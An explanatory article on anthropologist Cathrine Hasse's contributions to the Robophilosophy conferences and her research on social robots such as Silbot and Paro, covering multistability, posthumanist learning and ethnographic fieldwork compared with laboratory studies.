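# Cathrine Hasse at the Robophilosophy Conferences and in the Philosophy of Social Robots

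## What are the Robophilosophy conferences, and what has Cathrine Hasse done at them?

The Robophilosophy conferences are academic meetings about social robots, which are built to interact with people in ways they treat as social, for example by talking, gesturing or responding to touch. Philosophers at Aarhus University in Denmark began the series in 2014, and it has run every two years since. The conferences draw mainly on the humanities and social sciences. Cathrine Hasse, a professor of anthropology at Aarhus, helped to organise the second conference, in 2016. She ran workshops and gave talks there and at the third, in Vienna in 2018. She studies how people learn to live and work with technology, and she studied physics students before she turned to robots.

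### From physicists to robots

Hasse received her doctorate from Copenhagen University in 2000, according to *Cathrine Hasse*, a profile on the science and technology studies website STS Infrastructures. She joined a physics institute for her doctoral research and followed a group of young men and women through their first years as students. She went on following them for more than six years, according to her profile from the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (LCHC) in San Diego. Later projects took her to other countries. In one, UPGEM, she compared what people at universities in Denmark, Italy, Estonia, Finland and Poland regarded as the right and wrong ways of being a physicist, and how far gender played a part.

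This work uses ethnographic fieldwork, which means observing and talking with people where they live or work. The fieldworker usually stays for months or years and joins in as far as people allow. The fieldworker writes down both what they do and what they say about it, because the two often differ.

Hasse's biography in the University of Vienna's *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018), the programme of the Vienna conference, shows the link between physicists and robots in her work. Scientists and engineers have their own workplace cultures, and the machines they design end up in hospitals and schools, which have different cultures. Hasse had begun to study that difference. From 2011 to 2015 she coordinated Technucation, a Danish project on how people who use advanced technology at work understand it, and from 2016 to 2020 she led REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), a European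 Union project on robot makers and the people their robots affect.

Hasse told the university's newspaper, Omnibus, in its *Show me your office* interview that people are so adaptable that they will adjust to the machines and not the other way round. She said this is why it matters who takes part in developing the technology. Her group also had a rule against writing about any technology its members had not worked with themselves.

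She is now a full professor of educational anthropology at Aarhus University's Danish School of Education, which the conference programmes sometimes list as the Department of Education. In the university's *Meet a SHAPE researcher*, she describes more recent research, on how students use ChatGPT.

### Why the Aarhus philosophers started a conference

The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal wanted people to be able to interact with sociable robots "as if they were a person", a phrase that the organisers of the first conference quoted in Aarhus University's *Conference description*. People disagree about whether such interaction is really social. The definition above leaves the question open because it depends on how people treat the robot, not on what goes on inside it.

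Four philosophers, Johanna Seibt, Marco Nørskov, Raul Hakli and Raffaele Rodogno, founded the series in 2013 as part of a research project funded by the Velux Foundation, according to Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference Series*. Seibt coined the name that year. It deliberately echoes "robo-ethics", a term from the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, because the founders thought ethics was too narrow. In their welcome to the first conference, in Aarhus University's *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations* (2014), they argued that social robots raise problems for every branch of philosophy. In their view, philosophers had considered only human beings when asking what makes an action good or a decision rational, and now had to ask whether those conditions should apply to humans alone. The founders expected several questions to recur across the 46 talks: whether humans have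 capacities that no machine can simulate, whether existing concepts of social interaction can cover robots or philosophy needs new ones, and whether people should want social robots at all.

In the glossary entry *Robophilosophy*, Seibt defines the field as "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics". Philosophy *of* social robotics examines what people's acceptance of robots as partners means for inherited ideas of mind and society. Philosophy *for* social robotics serves the people who build and test the robots. They commonly write that a robot "recognizes" or "greets" someone, which borrows the vocabulary of human intention, and philosophers can offer them more exact terms. Philosophy *by* social robotics uses robots as instruments. A philosopher might program rival ethical theories into robots and compare the resulting decisions with people's moral intuitions.

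Researchers in the neighbouring field of human-robot interaction (HRI) study how people and robots interact, often through controlled experiments. At the 2014 conference, Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, described some typical work. His laboratory had introduced children and adults to a humanoid robot called Robovie to find out whether they would think it had moral standing, and whether adults would blame it for harm or keep its secret from another person.

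Two years later, Seibt and Nørskov criticised HRI in Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016* (2016), the programme of the second conference. They wrote that HRI researchers mostly worked without the humanities' knowledge of social and cultural life. They also objected to engineers first discovering what robots can do and somebody else deciding afterwards what robots should do. They thought that would be too late, so the conference was titled *What Social Robots Can and Should Do*.

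To serve these aims, a typical conference has six to eight keynote lectures, half-hour papers in four parallel tracks and eight to ten workshops or panels, often with some performance or installation art involving robots. It is also open to roboticists with theoretical questions that do not suit an engineering conference. HRI researchers have spoken at the conferences from the start, so the organisers' contrast with HRI is easy to exaggerate. In 2014, Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Hertfordshire gave a plenary lecture on companion robots that her group tests in a house, using a story to help participants imagine themselves in the situation. The humanities scholars could add different methods, including fieldwork, more than a new topic.

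Hasse became involved through a second organisation, TRANSOR (Transdisciplinary Studies in Social Robotics), a research network that the Aarhus philosophers created with colleagues from other disciplines after the 2014 conference. By October 2016 it had 89 members and had run workshops in Aarhus, Kolding and Copenhagen on social robotics methods, simulation and imagination. The 2016 conference was both the second Robophilosophy event and TRANSOR's fourth. Hasse sat on the network's steering committee, as did Gunhild Borggreen, who studies robots in Japanese art and visual culture, and the linguist Kerstin Fischer.

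### Her record, conference by conference

The table covers every conference so far. The volume numbers refer to *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence and Applications*, the IOS Press book series in which the proceedings appear.

| Year | Place | Hasse's role | Title | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Aarhus | None | – | Vol. 273: no paper |
| 2016 | Aarhus | TRANSOR steering committee; off-site co-organiser | *What Social Robots Can and Should Do* (the whole conference) | Vol. 290 |
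| 2016 | Aarhus | Workshop organiser, with Maja Hojer Bruun | "Robots in the Wild" | Vol. 290, pp. 373–377, as "Studying Robots in the Wild" |
| 2016 | Aarhus | Speaker | "Robot Learning – Posthuman or posthumanistic?" | Abstract in the programme |
| 2018 | Vienna | Workshop co-organiser | "Working with and alongside Robots: Forms and Modes of Co-Working" | Vol. 311, pp. 125–132 |
| 2018 | Vienna | Workshop co-organiser | "Exploring Ethical Responsibilities through Democratic Participation and Expert Panel Discussion" | Not in vol. 311; description in the programme |
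| 2018 | Vienna | Speaker | "Mini-publics: A new road to responsible robotics" | Not in vol. 311; abstract in the programme |
| 2020 | Online | No paper | – | Vol. 335: no paper |
| 2022 | Helsinki | None known | – | Vol. 366 |
| 2024 | Aarhus and online | None known | – | Vol. 397 |
| 2026 | Dublin | None known | – | – |

Hasse does not appear in the printed record of the 2014 conference. The alphabetical list of session speakers goes from Glenda Hannibal straight to Daniel Hromada, and the proceedings, *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations* (Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov 2014), contain no paper by her. This is not very surprising, because the founders conceived the first conference as a gathering of all the branches of philosophy, and the series began to attract the other humanities and social sciences in any number only from 2016. Hasse did become close to the founding circle.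 In her glossary entry, Seibt thanks her as one of the colleagues whose joint research lay behind the idea of robophilosophy.

Hasse was most involved in the 2016 conference, held from 17 to 21 October. It had 13 plenary lectures and 74 session and workshop talks, according to PhilArchive's *Results for 'robophilosophy'*. As an off-site organiser, she helped plan and publicise the conference and review submissions, and she contributed to an exhibition of robots as children imagine them. Her workshop with Bruun, an anthropologist at Aalborg University, filled Wednesday afternoon and covered robots in everyday settings such as nursing homes. Hasse opened it, and after five other presentations she gave the last talk, twenty minutes on what robots mean for theories of learning. Participants could also see the small humanoid robot Nao at work, and some tried it out.

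*Studying Robots in the Wild* (Bruun and Hasse, 2016) is most likely the workshop's description for the proceedings and not a separate study, since it is five pages long and has the same two names and almost the same title as the workshop.

In 2018 the conference was held outside Aarhus for the first time, hosted by the University of Vienna. Its theme was politics, power and public space, and one of its main topics was the organisation of work, which both of Hasse's workshops dealt with. She organised the first with Seibt, Borggreen, Fischer and Nørskov, but was not one of its speakers. The second was a REELER workshop with Stine Trentemøller and Jessica Sorensen from Aarhus and the economist Ben Vermeulen from the University of Hohenheim. The plan included live voting and an expert panel. Her own talk was about mini-publics, small groups of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and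 give their judgment.

Only the first of the two workshops appears in the proceedings. Coeckelbergh, Loh and colleagues (2018) included an eight-page description of it in *Envisioning Robots in Society*. The description has six authors, the five organisers and Hin-Yan Liu, and the list of authors doesn't show which of its ideas are Hasse's. The conference texts for the REELER workshop and the mini-publics talk are the short ones in the programme.

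The sources show no contribution by Hasse after the Vienna conference. The pandemic forced the 2020 conference online, and the table of contents in Nørskov, Seibt and Quick's *Culturally Sustainable Social Robotics* (2020) lists no paper by her. The evidence for the later conferences is thinner. She is not among the thirteen programme committee members listed for Helsinki in Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference 2022*, or the seven keynote speakers listed in Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference 2024*. *The Red Attraction Effect* (2026), a report on one of the papers from the seventh conference, records that it met at University College Dublin from 11 to 14 August 2026. The organisers' announcement, Robophilosophy Conference's *Connected Futures*, does not mention her. Committee members and keynote speakers are a small part of a conference with dozens of speakers, so she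 could still have given a talk in a parallel session or co-written a paper in any of these three years.

### How much the conference texts can carry

All the texts in this record are short. The abstracts of Hasse's two talks are between 200 and 250 words each, and her longest text is an eight-page description written with five co-authors. Abstracts and workshop proposals also come before the event, so they only announce the arguments to be made there. The programme text for "Robots in the Wild" consists largely of nine questions. In the mini-publics abstract, Hasse calls the research work in progress and says what it "points at". She reports no observations in either abstract.

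That makes these texts good evidence of what Hasse thought worth asking, and when, but poor evidence that her answers are right. Occasionally they also show an idea developing. In 2016, she included the question "Posthuman or posthumanistic?" in the title of her talk, and LCHC's list of her publications had a forthcoming book called *Posthuman Learning*. The book came out in 2020 as *Posthumanist Learning*, so she seems to have settled on the second term.

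The arguments themselves are in Hasse's longer publications, several of which are older than the talks. Her Vienna biography lists a 20-page chapter, "Multistable roboethics" (2015), and a 23-page article with Bruun and S. Hanghøj, "Studying social robots in practiced places" (2015). Where a conference abstract agrees with one of these, the longer text is the stronger source. The work on mini-publics is different because it came out of REELER, which was still under way when she spoke in Vienna.

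In the 2016 abstract, Hasse wrote that she found it useful to combine two traditions. One is cultural-historical theory, which goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and holds that people learn to think and act through the tools and signs of their culture. The other is postphenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde. Its members use concrete cases to study how technologies shape human experience and action. For example, people look through spectacles without noticing them but have to read a thermometer. Hasse also took from Ihde the thesis of multistability, which holds that one technology can have several stable uses and meanings.

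A theory that works for spectacles and thermometers may not work for robots that talk with people. Nørskov argued in 2015 that Ihde's classification of the relations between people and technologies fails to capture how complicated it is to interact with a robot, and Seibt agrees that it needs fundamental reworking.

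## What does it mean to say that a robot is multistable?

Ihde's argument for multistability starts from ambiguous drawings such as the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube that doesn't show which face is in front. A viewer can see the cube from above or from below. Both views fit the lines equally well, and each lasts until the viewer switches to the other.

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to people. To find what is essential to a thing, he took an example, varied its features in imagination and identified what stayed the same in every variation. Ihde used the same method but got a different result, as Aagaard, Friis and colleagues explain in *Postphenomenological Methodologies* (2018), a collection that Hasse co-edited. When Ihde varied the cube, he found several stable ways of seeing it and no essence behind them.

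He then made the same claim about technologies. People usually light candles or cigarettes with a lighter, but they can also open bottles with it, and neither is its essential use. The philosopher Robert Rosenberger adds that a thing's physical make-up limits what people can do with it. A lighter is hard enough to lever off a bottle cap, but it wouldn't work as a pillow. Some machines have no workable use. MERO, a talking-head robot, came to a Danish rehabilitation centre with a neck motor too weak to hold the head up. Hasse (2017) reports in *Innovation i kulturøkologier* ("Innovation in cultural ecologies") that the staff could find no place for it.

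The use people settle on matters because each use changes what they notice. Ihde's example is a dentist's probe, which makes a tooth's texture and hardness easier to feel but its moisture and temperature harder to feel. Rosenberger (2016), in *Husserl's Missing Multistability*, credits the idea of multistability with keeping Ihde's school from the errors of determinism, the view that technology dictates what people do, and instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral means to whatever ends people already have.

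The cube is an imperfect model for a robot, however, because it leaves out how people come to have a use for a thing. A viewer can switch between views of the cube in a second, without help. Turning a robot from a language teacher into a dementia trainer requires other people to program it, make room for it and show everyone what to do.

### What people learn to see in an instrument

Hasse turned to Vygotsky for this missing part. In his account, young children are governed by what they see. As they learn words and concepts, they become able to direct their attention on purpose and to consider things that are past, expected or abstract. Hasse wanted to combine Ihde's account of how instruments change a person's perception with Vygotsky's account of how signs learned from other people change it. In her chapter of the collection by Aagaard and colleagues, she therefore writes of "human-human-technology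 relations", whereas Ihde had described relations between one human, a technology and a world. Her 2013 article "Artefacts That Talk" also combines the two accounts in its subtitle, which calls technologies "multistable signs and tools".

The chapter's main example is a telescope. In 1996 Hasse enrolled as a physics student, and her class visited the observatory at Brorfelde in Denmark to use a telescope that professional astronomers no longer needed. One student, Viggo, complained about having to learn on obsolete instruments. Another, Jacob, wanted to learn the basics before he moved on to better ones. The teachers told stories of earlier students who had sat through cold nights in thermal suits. For the students who took these stories seriously, learning to handle the telescope was an initiation into astronomy. Jacob stayed, but Viggo and some others left within the first year.

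Later the teacher asked the students to measure a spectrum of Saturn's rings with a ruler, working alone and as exactly as possible. Hasse was afraid of getting it wrong and glanced at her neighbour's numbers, then noticed that he was glancing at the next student's. Several students adjusted their results to stay close to the rest, and her later interviews confirmed that many were afraid of looking stupid.

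Although a ruler has one obvious use, what the students did with it depended on what they had learned about being a physicist. Hasse later observed staff at physics departments and found similar tendencies among trained physicists. Because she had arrived believing that physicists measure exactly, she could hardly have discovered these tendencies by examining her own experience at a desk, as philosophers of technology often do.

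### Silbot and Paro

Hasse wrote about Paro, a plush robot seal, in "Artefacts That Talk" and about Silbot, a Korean robot, in "Multistable Roboethics". "Multistable Roboethics" appeared in Friis and Crease's *Technoscience and Postphenomenology* (2015), a collection meant to take Ihde's work into fields he had never tackled. Silbot's makers changed their minds about what the robot was for.

The Korean institute KIST designed the robot, then called EngKey, to teach English in schools. In another chapter of the book by Aagaard and colleagues, Lasse Blond and Kasper Schiølin trace the robot's travels and write that the pupils' teacher controlled it from another room. In that classroom the robot was an extension of the teacher, who was responsible for what it did. The ethical question there is whether the pupils knew who was controlling it.

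KIST's director of robotics then came to believe that the robot might treat or slow dementia. The institute reprogrammed it to lead older people through mental exercises on tablets, and Helsinki and Aarhus tried it from the autumn of 2011. At the Danish centre where Hasse and her group followed it, Silbot trained 32 people in groups of eight. It drove around the room, set tasks and commented on the answers.

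The robot's lines were direct translations from Korean. It scolded people who answered wrongly or too slowly, and sometimes suggested that they were drunk. Some told it to shut up. Others blushed when it stopped in front of them and blinked and smiled. Hasse uses Ihde's term "quasi-other" for something that people address as if it were somebody, although they know it is a machine. A teacher no longer spoke through the robot, so the question was now whether a machine may rebuke or embarrass people in rehabilitation.

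The managers and the staff had other concerns. Hasse calls Silbot a culture marker for the managers who bought it, a sign that the municipality was ready to innovate. By her account they had not bought it to meet a need in the daily work, which raises a question about how public money was spent. For the staff it was an unfinished tool that they could not throw out, and they spent much time getting it to praise people. They had reason to ask who should do that work and who would train them for it.

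It is less clear why the scolding was received so badly in Denmark. A member of staff told Hasse's group that it came from a Korean approach to learning, with a winner and a loser. Blond and Schiølin suggest that age and health could be part of the explanation, since Silbot had dealt with healthy schoolchildren in Korea. Hasse's theory would favour the staff member's explanation, because it concerns what people have learned. Silbot was also tried at a dementia centre in Seoul, and the reactions there could help to distinguish between the two explanations, but Blond and Schiølin do not report them.

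One may also doubt that Silbot is one robot with several uses. A lighter stays the same when somebody opens a bottle with it, but KIST gave Silbot new software for its new job and later changed its language and exercises to suit the Danes. The robot eventually told stories about Viking kings. Blond and Schiølin still call it multistable, but much of what they describe is people altering a technology to fit a culture.

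The robot seal Paro is clearer evidence of multistability, because nobody rebuilt it. Weirsøe (2019), who interviewed Hasse for *Robotter kommer til kort i omsorgsarbejde* ("Robots fall short in care work"), describes a woman of 89 with dementia who cuddled the seal and talked to it. Hasse told her about a man in the same nursing home who was furious when the staff gave him one, because he thought they were looking down on him by handing him a soft toy. Some residents with dementia believe that the seal is alive, and when its battery runs out they may think it has died.

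### What is left for roboethics to judge

If Hasse is right, whether Paro is a good thing depends on the person and the practice. A municipality therefore can't approve the robot seal for all its nursing homes in a single decision, and the seal's success with one resident is weak evidence that it will work for the next.

Research on robot animals supports her even on deception, where a general rule might seem safest. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* found a gap between the guidelines on misinformation and the situations in which people use the robots. People with dementia could be amused by an animal they thought was fake and afraid of one they thought was real. Care workers often put responding to a resident ahead of making clear that the animal was a robot.

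But some features of a robot matter wherever it is used. A robot that can crush fingers is dangerous in a school and in a nursing home, and one that sends recordings of its users to the manufacturer invades their privacy in both. So people can still judge a robot's design before they know where it will be used.

Hasse also told Weirsøe that robots cannot replace people in social relations and never will. This claim covers all robots in all practices, and multistability does not support it. She could defend it as a claim about what the material allows, but then she would have to argue from what robots can do, which changes quickly.

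### Learning without the lone learner

In her 2016 talk, "Robot Learning – Posthuman or posthumanistic?", Hasse turned from robots to theories of learning. In her abstract in the Aarhus University programme, she objects that the vast majority of cognitive and behavioural theories, and some constructionist ones, assume an autonomous individual who learns in a world of separate objects. If they mention technology at all, she writes, they treat it as a tool separate from the learner.

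On that picture, a Silbot training session consists of eight people who each get better or worse at some exercises. The picture leaves out both the staff, who learned a new job, and what the participants learned together, such as how to talk to the robot and when to ignore it.

The charge is hard to check because the abstract does not name any theory it applies to. It does not fit Vygotsky's tradition, which Hasse draws on for her own proposal, so her target must be the theories that leave him out.

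The question in her title depends on the difference between "posthuman" and "posthumanist." "Posthuman" usually describes a being, such as a person whose body has merged with machines, while "posthumanist" describes a way of thinking that does not take for granted what a human being is. Hasse asked how anyone can speak of posthumans before knowing what a human is. She suggested that learning is the basic process that transforms humans and has done so since the species began. If so, robots and implants are part of a long history, and less of a break with it than talk of the posthuman implies. She wanted a new theory of learning that would cover both complex, unpredictable technologies and changing ideas of the human.

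*Posthumanist Learning* (2020) is her attempt at that theory, drawing on psychology, education and anthropology. In the subtitle she promises to show what robots and cyborgs teach people about being "ultra-social". In this view, people learn collectively what things are and why they matter. Vignettes between the chapters cover subjects including the robots Jibo and Telenoid and, again, students becoming physicists.

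### What humanlike robots say about people

In the same year Hasse (2020), in *Mennesketeknologi* ("Human technology"), asked whether engineers who build humanlike robots can now teach people more about being human than anthropologists can. One of the main figures in the robot documentaries she had been watching during the pandemic was Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese engineer who builds such robots to find out what a human is. Ishiguro believes that the body is irrelevant to being human, and that people are already 80 to 90 per cent robot because their lives depend so much on technology. He built Telenoid, a pale figure with stumps for arms, to express the human being without nationality, ethnicity, gender or class. But if people become human by learning in a culture, as Hasse thinks, removing the culture does not leave a purer human being.

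Her strongest evidence comes from a 2019 visit to Ishiguro's laboratory in Osaka, where she sat in front of three screens and operated his robot double with an ordinary game controller. To spectators in the next room, the double could pass for an intelligent being that moved its lips and hands and conversed in a metallic male voice. Hasse calls it a wax-doll telephone. It is a good example of multistability because the same machine was one thing to the audience and, at the same moment, another to the operator. The ethical question is whether anyone tells the audience that a person is operating the robot.

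Hasse also considers whether anthropologists should learn from engineers to see robots as social beings, as her fellow anthropologist Tim Ingold learned from Sami herders to see reindeer. She says no, because engineers don't see robots that way themselves. Her group visited more than 20 robot laboratories in three years, and she reports that the engineers there treated their robots as machines in their everyday work, whatever they hoped for the future. But in the films, the robots appear as autonomous individuals. Hasse thinks this reflects an individualistic idea of the human, much like the one she had found in theories of learning.

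Hasse writes that the engineers treat robots as the machines "they are", which seems to conflict with multistability because it sounds as if robots have an essence. The two positions are compatible if multistability is only about uses and meanings, because one mechanism can have many of those. But then a robot is the same thing in every practice, whereas her argument sometimes suggests that it is a different thing in each. Part of the essay is also out of date. Hasse found that robots without a hidden operator were far less convincing than the ones in the films, but software can now hold long conversations by itself.

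### Objections

Listing a thing's uses does not establish which use to prefer. Rosenberger wrote in 2016 that philosophers had only begun to work out what multistability implies. He proposes identifying several stable uses of a thing and contrasting them critically, a method that Rosenberger (2023) calls variational cross-examination. In his study of subway benches, passengers see a bench as a place to sit, while homeless people see it as a place to sleep. By talking to homeless people, Rosenberger came to see a bench with separate seats as one that keeps them from lying down. The contrast reveals a decision that most passengers would never notice, but it does not settle whether that decision was right.

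Ihde might not accept that it is a further question. In his foreword to the book by Aagaard and colleagues, he sides with the American pragmatists, who reject a sharp division between facts and values, and he worries that many of his European colleagues have not taken this to heart. On this view, a good description of a practice already includes what is going wrong in it. That works for Silbot's scolding, because anyone who hears what happened can see the problem. It works less well for Paro, because people who agree on every detail may still disagree about whether it is acceptable to comfort someone with a machine she believes is alive.

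Other critics, Blond and Schiølin, argue that the school focuses too much on the technology and has neglected the people who use it and the world they live in. They want researchers to consider a user's age, health and mood, as well as the laws, language and history of the country. These factors clearly matter, but the list could be extended indefinitely, and a researcher with enough factors to choose from can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

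Ownership and control are a more serious difficulty for Hasse. In *Innovation i kulturøkologier*, she grants that the sociologist George Ritzer has a point when he argues that technology increasingly controls people. She writes that people and robots become entangled on the technology's terms, and at the Danish centre the staff did rearrange their working days. If managers decide that a robot stays and its makers decide how much of it anyone can change, its many possible uses give little freedom to the people who work with it.

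In the book by Aagaard and colleagues, Moa Petersén, who studied biohackers in Sweden, raises the problem that if a technology is something different for each person, it is hard to make any valid claim about it except that it is multistable. She proposes that researchers go back and forth between individuals, where they find variety, and the wider network, where they find regular patterns.

Even then they need a standard for comparing the patterns, as the two trials of Silbot show. KIST said it had evidence that the robot helped against dementia, but published it only in Korean. According to Blond, who spoke to Weirsøe, two Finnish doctors rejected the results, so Helsinki tested Silbot as entertainment and concluded that it was very expensive entertainment. In Aarhus the staff saw that people with dementia became more motivated and cheerful, and the city kept the robot, although no scientific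 study had tested whether the training slowed the disease. The cities reached opposite verdicts partly because they wanted different things from the robot. A fuller description of each trial would not settle which city was right, because someone would first have to decide whether Silbot was there to treat people or to cheer them up, and how much that was worth.

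## What does fieldwork show about robots that laboratory studies miss?

Hasse and Bruun called their 2016 workshop "Robots in the Wild". In the conference programme, they use "the wild" to mean the institutions where people meet robots such as Silbot, Paro and Nao. They contrast these robots with those in controlled laboratory settings and with the two-dimensional robots of films and games.

In a laboratory, researchers choose the room, the task and the participants, and an engineer is usually nearby to restart the robot. In a nursing home, the staff have to do that. Hasse and Bruun wrote that robots in the wild "apparently" require considerable learning from people. Using Nao as their example, they asked whether people describe it in terms so technical that newcomers feel excluded, or so simple that nobody realises how hard it is to get the robot to work.

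They also asked when, where and why people accept or reject robots, whether a robot developed in Japan can work in Denmark, and how field studies challenge common ideas about autonomy. The proceedings paper by Bruun and Hasse probably doesn't go much further, because *What Social Robots Can and Should Do* (edited by Seibt, Nørskov and Schack Andersen, 2016) includes the workshop contributions as abstracts.

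Hasse, Gertrud Lynge Esbensen and Matias Breum studied robots in classrooms across Denmark and found some evidence of what robots require from the people around them. According to Aarhus University's *HRI research activities*, schools often bought robots to engage less academic pupils, which partly worked. But many schools bought them without a clear teaching plan and rarely used them to teach subject content, and teachers often asked for guidance. The project also collected more than 100 children's drawings of robots, which showed widely different ideas of what a robot is.

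### A practiced place

A year before the workshop, Bruun, Hanghøj and Hasse (2015) argued for fieldwork in *Studying Social Robots in Practiced Places*, based on a study of how staff and residents at a Danish rehabilitation centre dealt with two social robots. The university's summary doesn't name the robots. It shows pictures of Paro and Telenoid, but Hasse also followed Silbot and MERO at a Danish centre, so it is not certain which pair was studied.

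Bruun and colleagues' main finding was that staff and management had to learn too, not only the residents. Engineers speak of the "end-user", which in a rehabilitation centre suggests the resident in front of the robot. Bruun and colleagues found that the robots also changed professional practices, social relations and what people valued. For example, staff spent time making Silbot politer, and an experimenter who tested only the residents would have missed most of that work.

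The phrase "practiced place" echoes the French historian Michel de Certeau, who argued that planners lay out a street but the people who walk there make it what it is. Similarly, the purpose of a room in a rehabilitation centre depends on what people do there, not just on the floor plan. The same room may be a training room in the morning and a showroom when visitors come to see the robot. Bruun and colleagues describe fieldwork as a way of finding these different contexts, and they connect it to multistability.

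If the fieldworker has to find out which contexts are relevant, nobody can write the procedure in advance, so a second team could not repeat the study step by step to check it. Lasse Blond, who follows the article on questions of method, reports its view that ethnographic method is difficult to describe in fixed terms because fieldworkers adapt to the setting.

In her own workshop talk, also about a Danish rehabilitation centre, Bruun argued that ethical debates about what robots should do start from people's experiences and relations in a particular place. She wanted to know how the staff classified the robots and what roles they imagined for them.

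### The work around the robot

Blond spoke at the workshop about Silbot's move from South Korea to Denmark and Finland. He gives a fuller account in *Studying robots outside the lab* (Blond 2019), which draws on two years of fieldwork. He interviewed seven people in Aarhus, some more than once, and six in Helsinki. He read contracts, evaluations and a journal by the first Danish instructor. He also watched three training events for new instructors, three ordinary sessions with older people and several demonstrations.

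When Silbot arrived in 2011, only eight of its 16 games worked. Bright sunlight interfered with its sensors, and more than once it drove off its chequered floor into a wall or the furniture. Its makers had set one game's motion sensor for people of average Korean height, so the sensor missed some of the taller Danes' movements. The robot also mispronounced a Danish verb, asking players whether they were "murdering" themselves instead of enjoying themselves. One puzzle had 16 pieces and a ten-second limit.

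The instructors made up for all this. They explained the rules on a blackboard, repeated what the robot had said and let people finish a puzzle after time had run out. When Silbot told the players to buck up, one instructor suggested it might be tired of playing the same games. The municipality wrote a detailed manual, and the first instructor thought Silbot was only "a funny fellow" without it.

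Interviews alone would have missed the work of keeping the robot running. The project manager told Blond that the robot was fully functional and needed no constant adjustment. But during his fieldwork, the newer model drove off its floor and hit the table in front of him, and the instructor had to rush over and grab it. On another day he helped her move the entire floor because that was easier than recalibrating the robot. People who do this kind of work every day tend to leave it out when they describe their jobs, so the manager was not necessarily hiding anything.

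Fieldwork also let Blond see how slowly the robot became routine. HRI researchers studying domestic robots had found that routines formed after two to six months, and they proposed two months as a baseline for long-term research. Blond writes that Silbot took more than five years, although he also writes that it had been running day to day since 2015, four years after it arrived. Either way, a two-month study would have ended long before the robot had a settled use.

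He has less evidence about the older people themselves, because all his interviewees were instructors, managers or other professionals. His account of the players' reactions comes from the first instructor, who said they were startled by the robot's rudeness and then began to laugh at it and excuse it.

Mia Krogager Mathiasen's workshop talk was about infant simulators, baby robots that Danish municipalities use to give vulnerable young people a preview of parenthood. She spent three months in Svendborg following programmes with nine participants. Her abstract reports that caring for the robot let them act out a possible future, and that this was generally seen as leading them to decide to postpone parenthood or give it up. But the robot prompted them to reflect only when there were certain relations between the people and things around it, so a municipality that bought the simulators without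 the programme might not get the same result. Mathiasen also raised the ethical question of whether local government should use a machine to influence such a decision.

At Hasse's 2018 workshop in Vienna, Niels Christian Mossfeldt Nickelsen presented research on robots that feed people who have little or no use of their arms. His talk drew on observed meals and 11 interviews with roboticists and affected stakeholders, according to his abstract in the University of Vienna programme. His earlier paper, *Criteria of implementing feeding assistance robots in disability care* (Nickelsen 2013), drew on observations from a pilot project with 30 disabled people in three Danish boroughs.

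Nickelsen found that feeding robots, which would seem to save care workers time, seriously disrupted existing routines. The food had to be of a certain kind and prepared in a particular way, and the care worker still had to watch the meal closely. The authorities supported the technology, yet suitable users were hard to find and the robots were hard to keep in use. Nickelsen compared one person who had used the robot successfully for a long time with another who had to stop because of neck pain. The two cases show that a robot can work for one person but not another, so the number of robots delivered would be a poor measure of success.

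The three studies agree that a robot's usefulness depends on work that its makers did not plan for or its buyers did not see. They are not fully independent of one another or of Hasse, who was one of Blond's doctoral supervisors and works at the same school as Nickelsen.

### What experiments can do better

None of these researchers can say how often the events they observed happen. The current instructor told Blond that Silbot had technical problems only once in a while. Blond saw several, but he attended few sessions, and a log of every session would show the rate more reliably.

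Field studies cannot measure a robot's average effect either. Some of Mathiasen's nine participants might have postponed parenthood without holding a baby robot. To find out, someone would have to compare a large group who had the robot with a similar group who did not. Finding out whether Silbot's exercises slow dementia would require the same kind of comparison, because watching people play cannot show this.

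Causes are even harder to establish in fieldwork, because many things change at once. Over the years in Aarhus, Silbot got a new body and politer language, and the instructors got a manual and more practice. Blond can show that the training became workable, but he can't say how much each change contributed.

Kerstin Fischer, Hasse's colleague in TRANSOR, defended experiments at the same 2016 conference. Her talk was about using robots as confederates, the psychologist's term for participants who secretly work for the researcher. A robot can repeat its behavior exactly, which a human confederate never does, so the experimenter can alter one feature and see what difference it makes. Fischer's abstract in the proceedings claims that this combines the advantages of observation and controlled experiment.

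Fischer's method could help to explain why people in Denmark took Silbot's scolding so badly. An experimenter could recruit people of the same age and health in Seoul and Aarhus, and have the robot scold some groups and praise others. But Fischer goes too far if she means that such experiments can replace observation, because they would not show how an instructor rearranges her week or what happens in a robot's fourth year.

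Close observation can show how people make a robot seem social in a laboratory as well as in the field. Morana Alač, an ethnographer whose work Blond relies on, watched adults and toddlers with a social robot in a laboratory. The adults spoke to the robot and on its behalf, much as the Danish instructors did for Silbot, and without that support the toddlers lost interest. In the nursing home, researchers can also observe the robot over a longer period, during ordinary work and without the engineers present.

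HRI researchers were also leaving the laboratory. *The challenge (not) to go wild!*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, announced a workshop where they could compare good practice and pitfalls in studying robots in homes, care facilities and kindergartens. In *Becoming Real*, an anthropologist's proposal for evaluating robots, Veling (2017) argues only that ethnography should complement the experimental method. That is easier to defend than the suggestion that HRI has been studying robots in the wrong place.

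People who buy robots also complain that research takes too long. Birgitte Halle and Michelle Nielsen, who tested robots for the City of Aarhus, told the 2016 workshop that the municipality needed solutions now. They ran a small trial and then a larger one, adjusting the test as they went. This approach is quicker than two years of fieldwork, but it is no better at isolating causes because the test keeps changing.

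### The reply to the charge of anecdote

In *The multi-variation approach*, Hasse (2019) admits that it is often difficult to make wider claims from ethnography, and that she has had to defend her projects against the charge that they rest on local "anecdotes". She also criticizes her own discipline, writing that anthropologists once stayed for a year or more but now often visit for between a few days and a couple of months, while readers still expect a general picture.

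Part of her reply is that HRI researchers and ethnographers mean different things by a case. In HRI, a case study is often a situation that the researchers have set up themselves. Ethnographers choose a site but rarely create the situations they study there, because they want to know how people and robots get on in everyday life. This is a fair defence of studying a single nursing home, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about other nursing homes.

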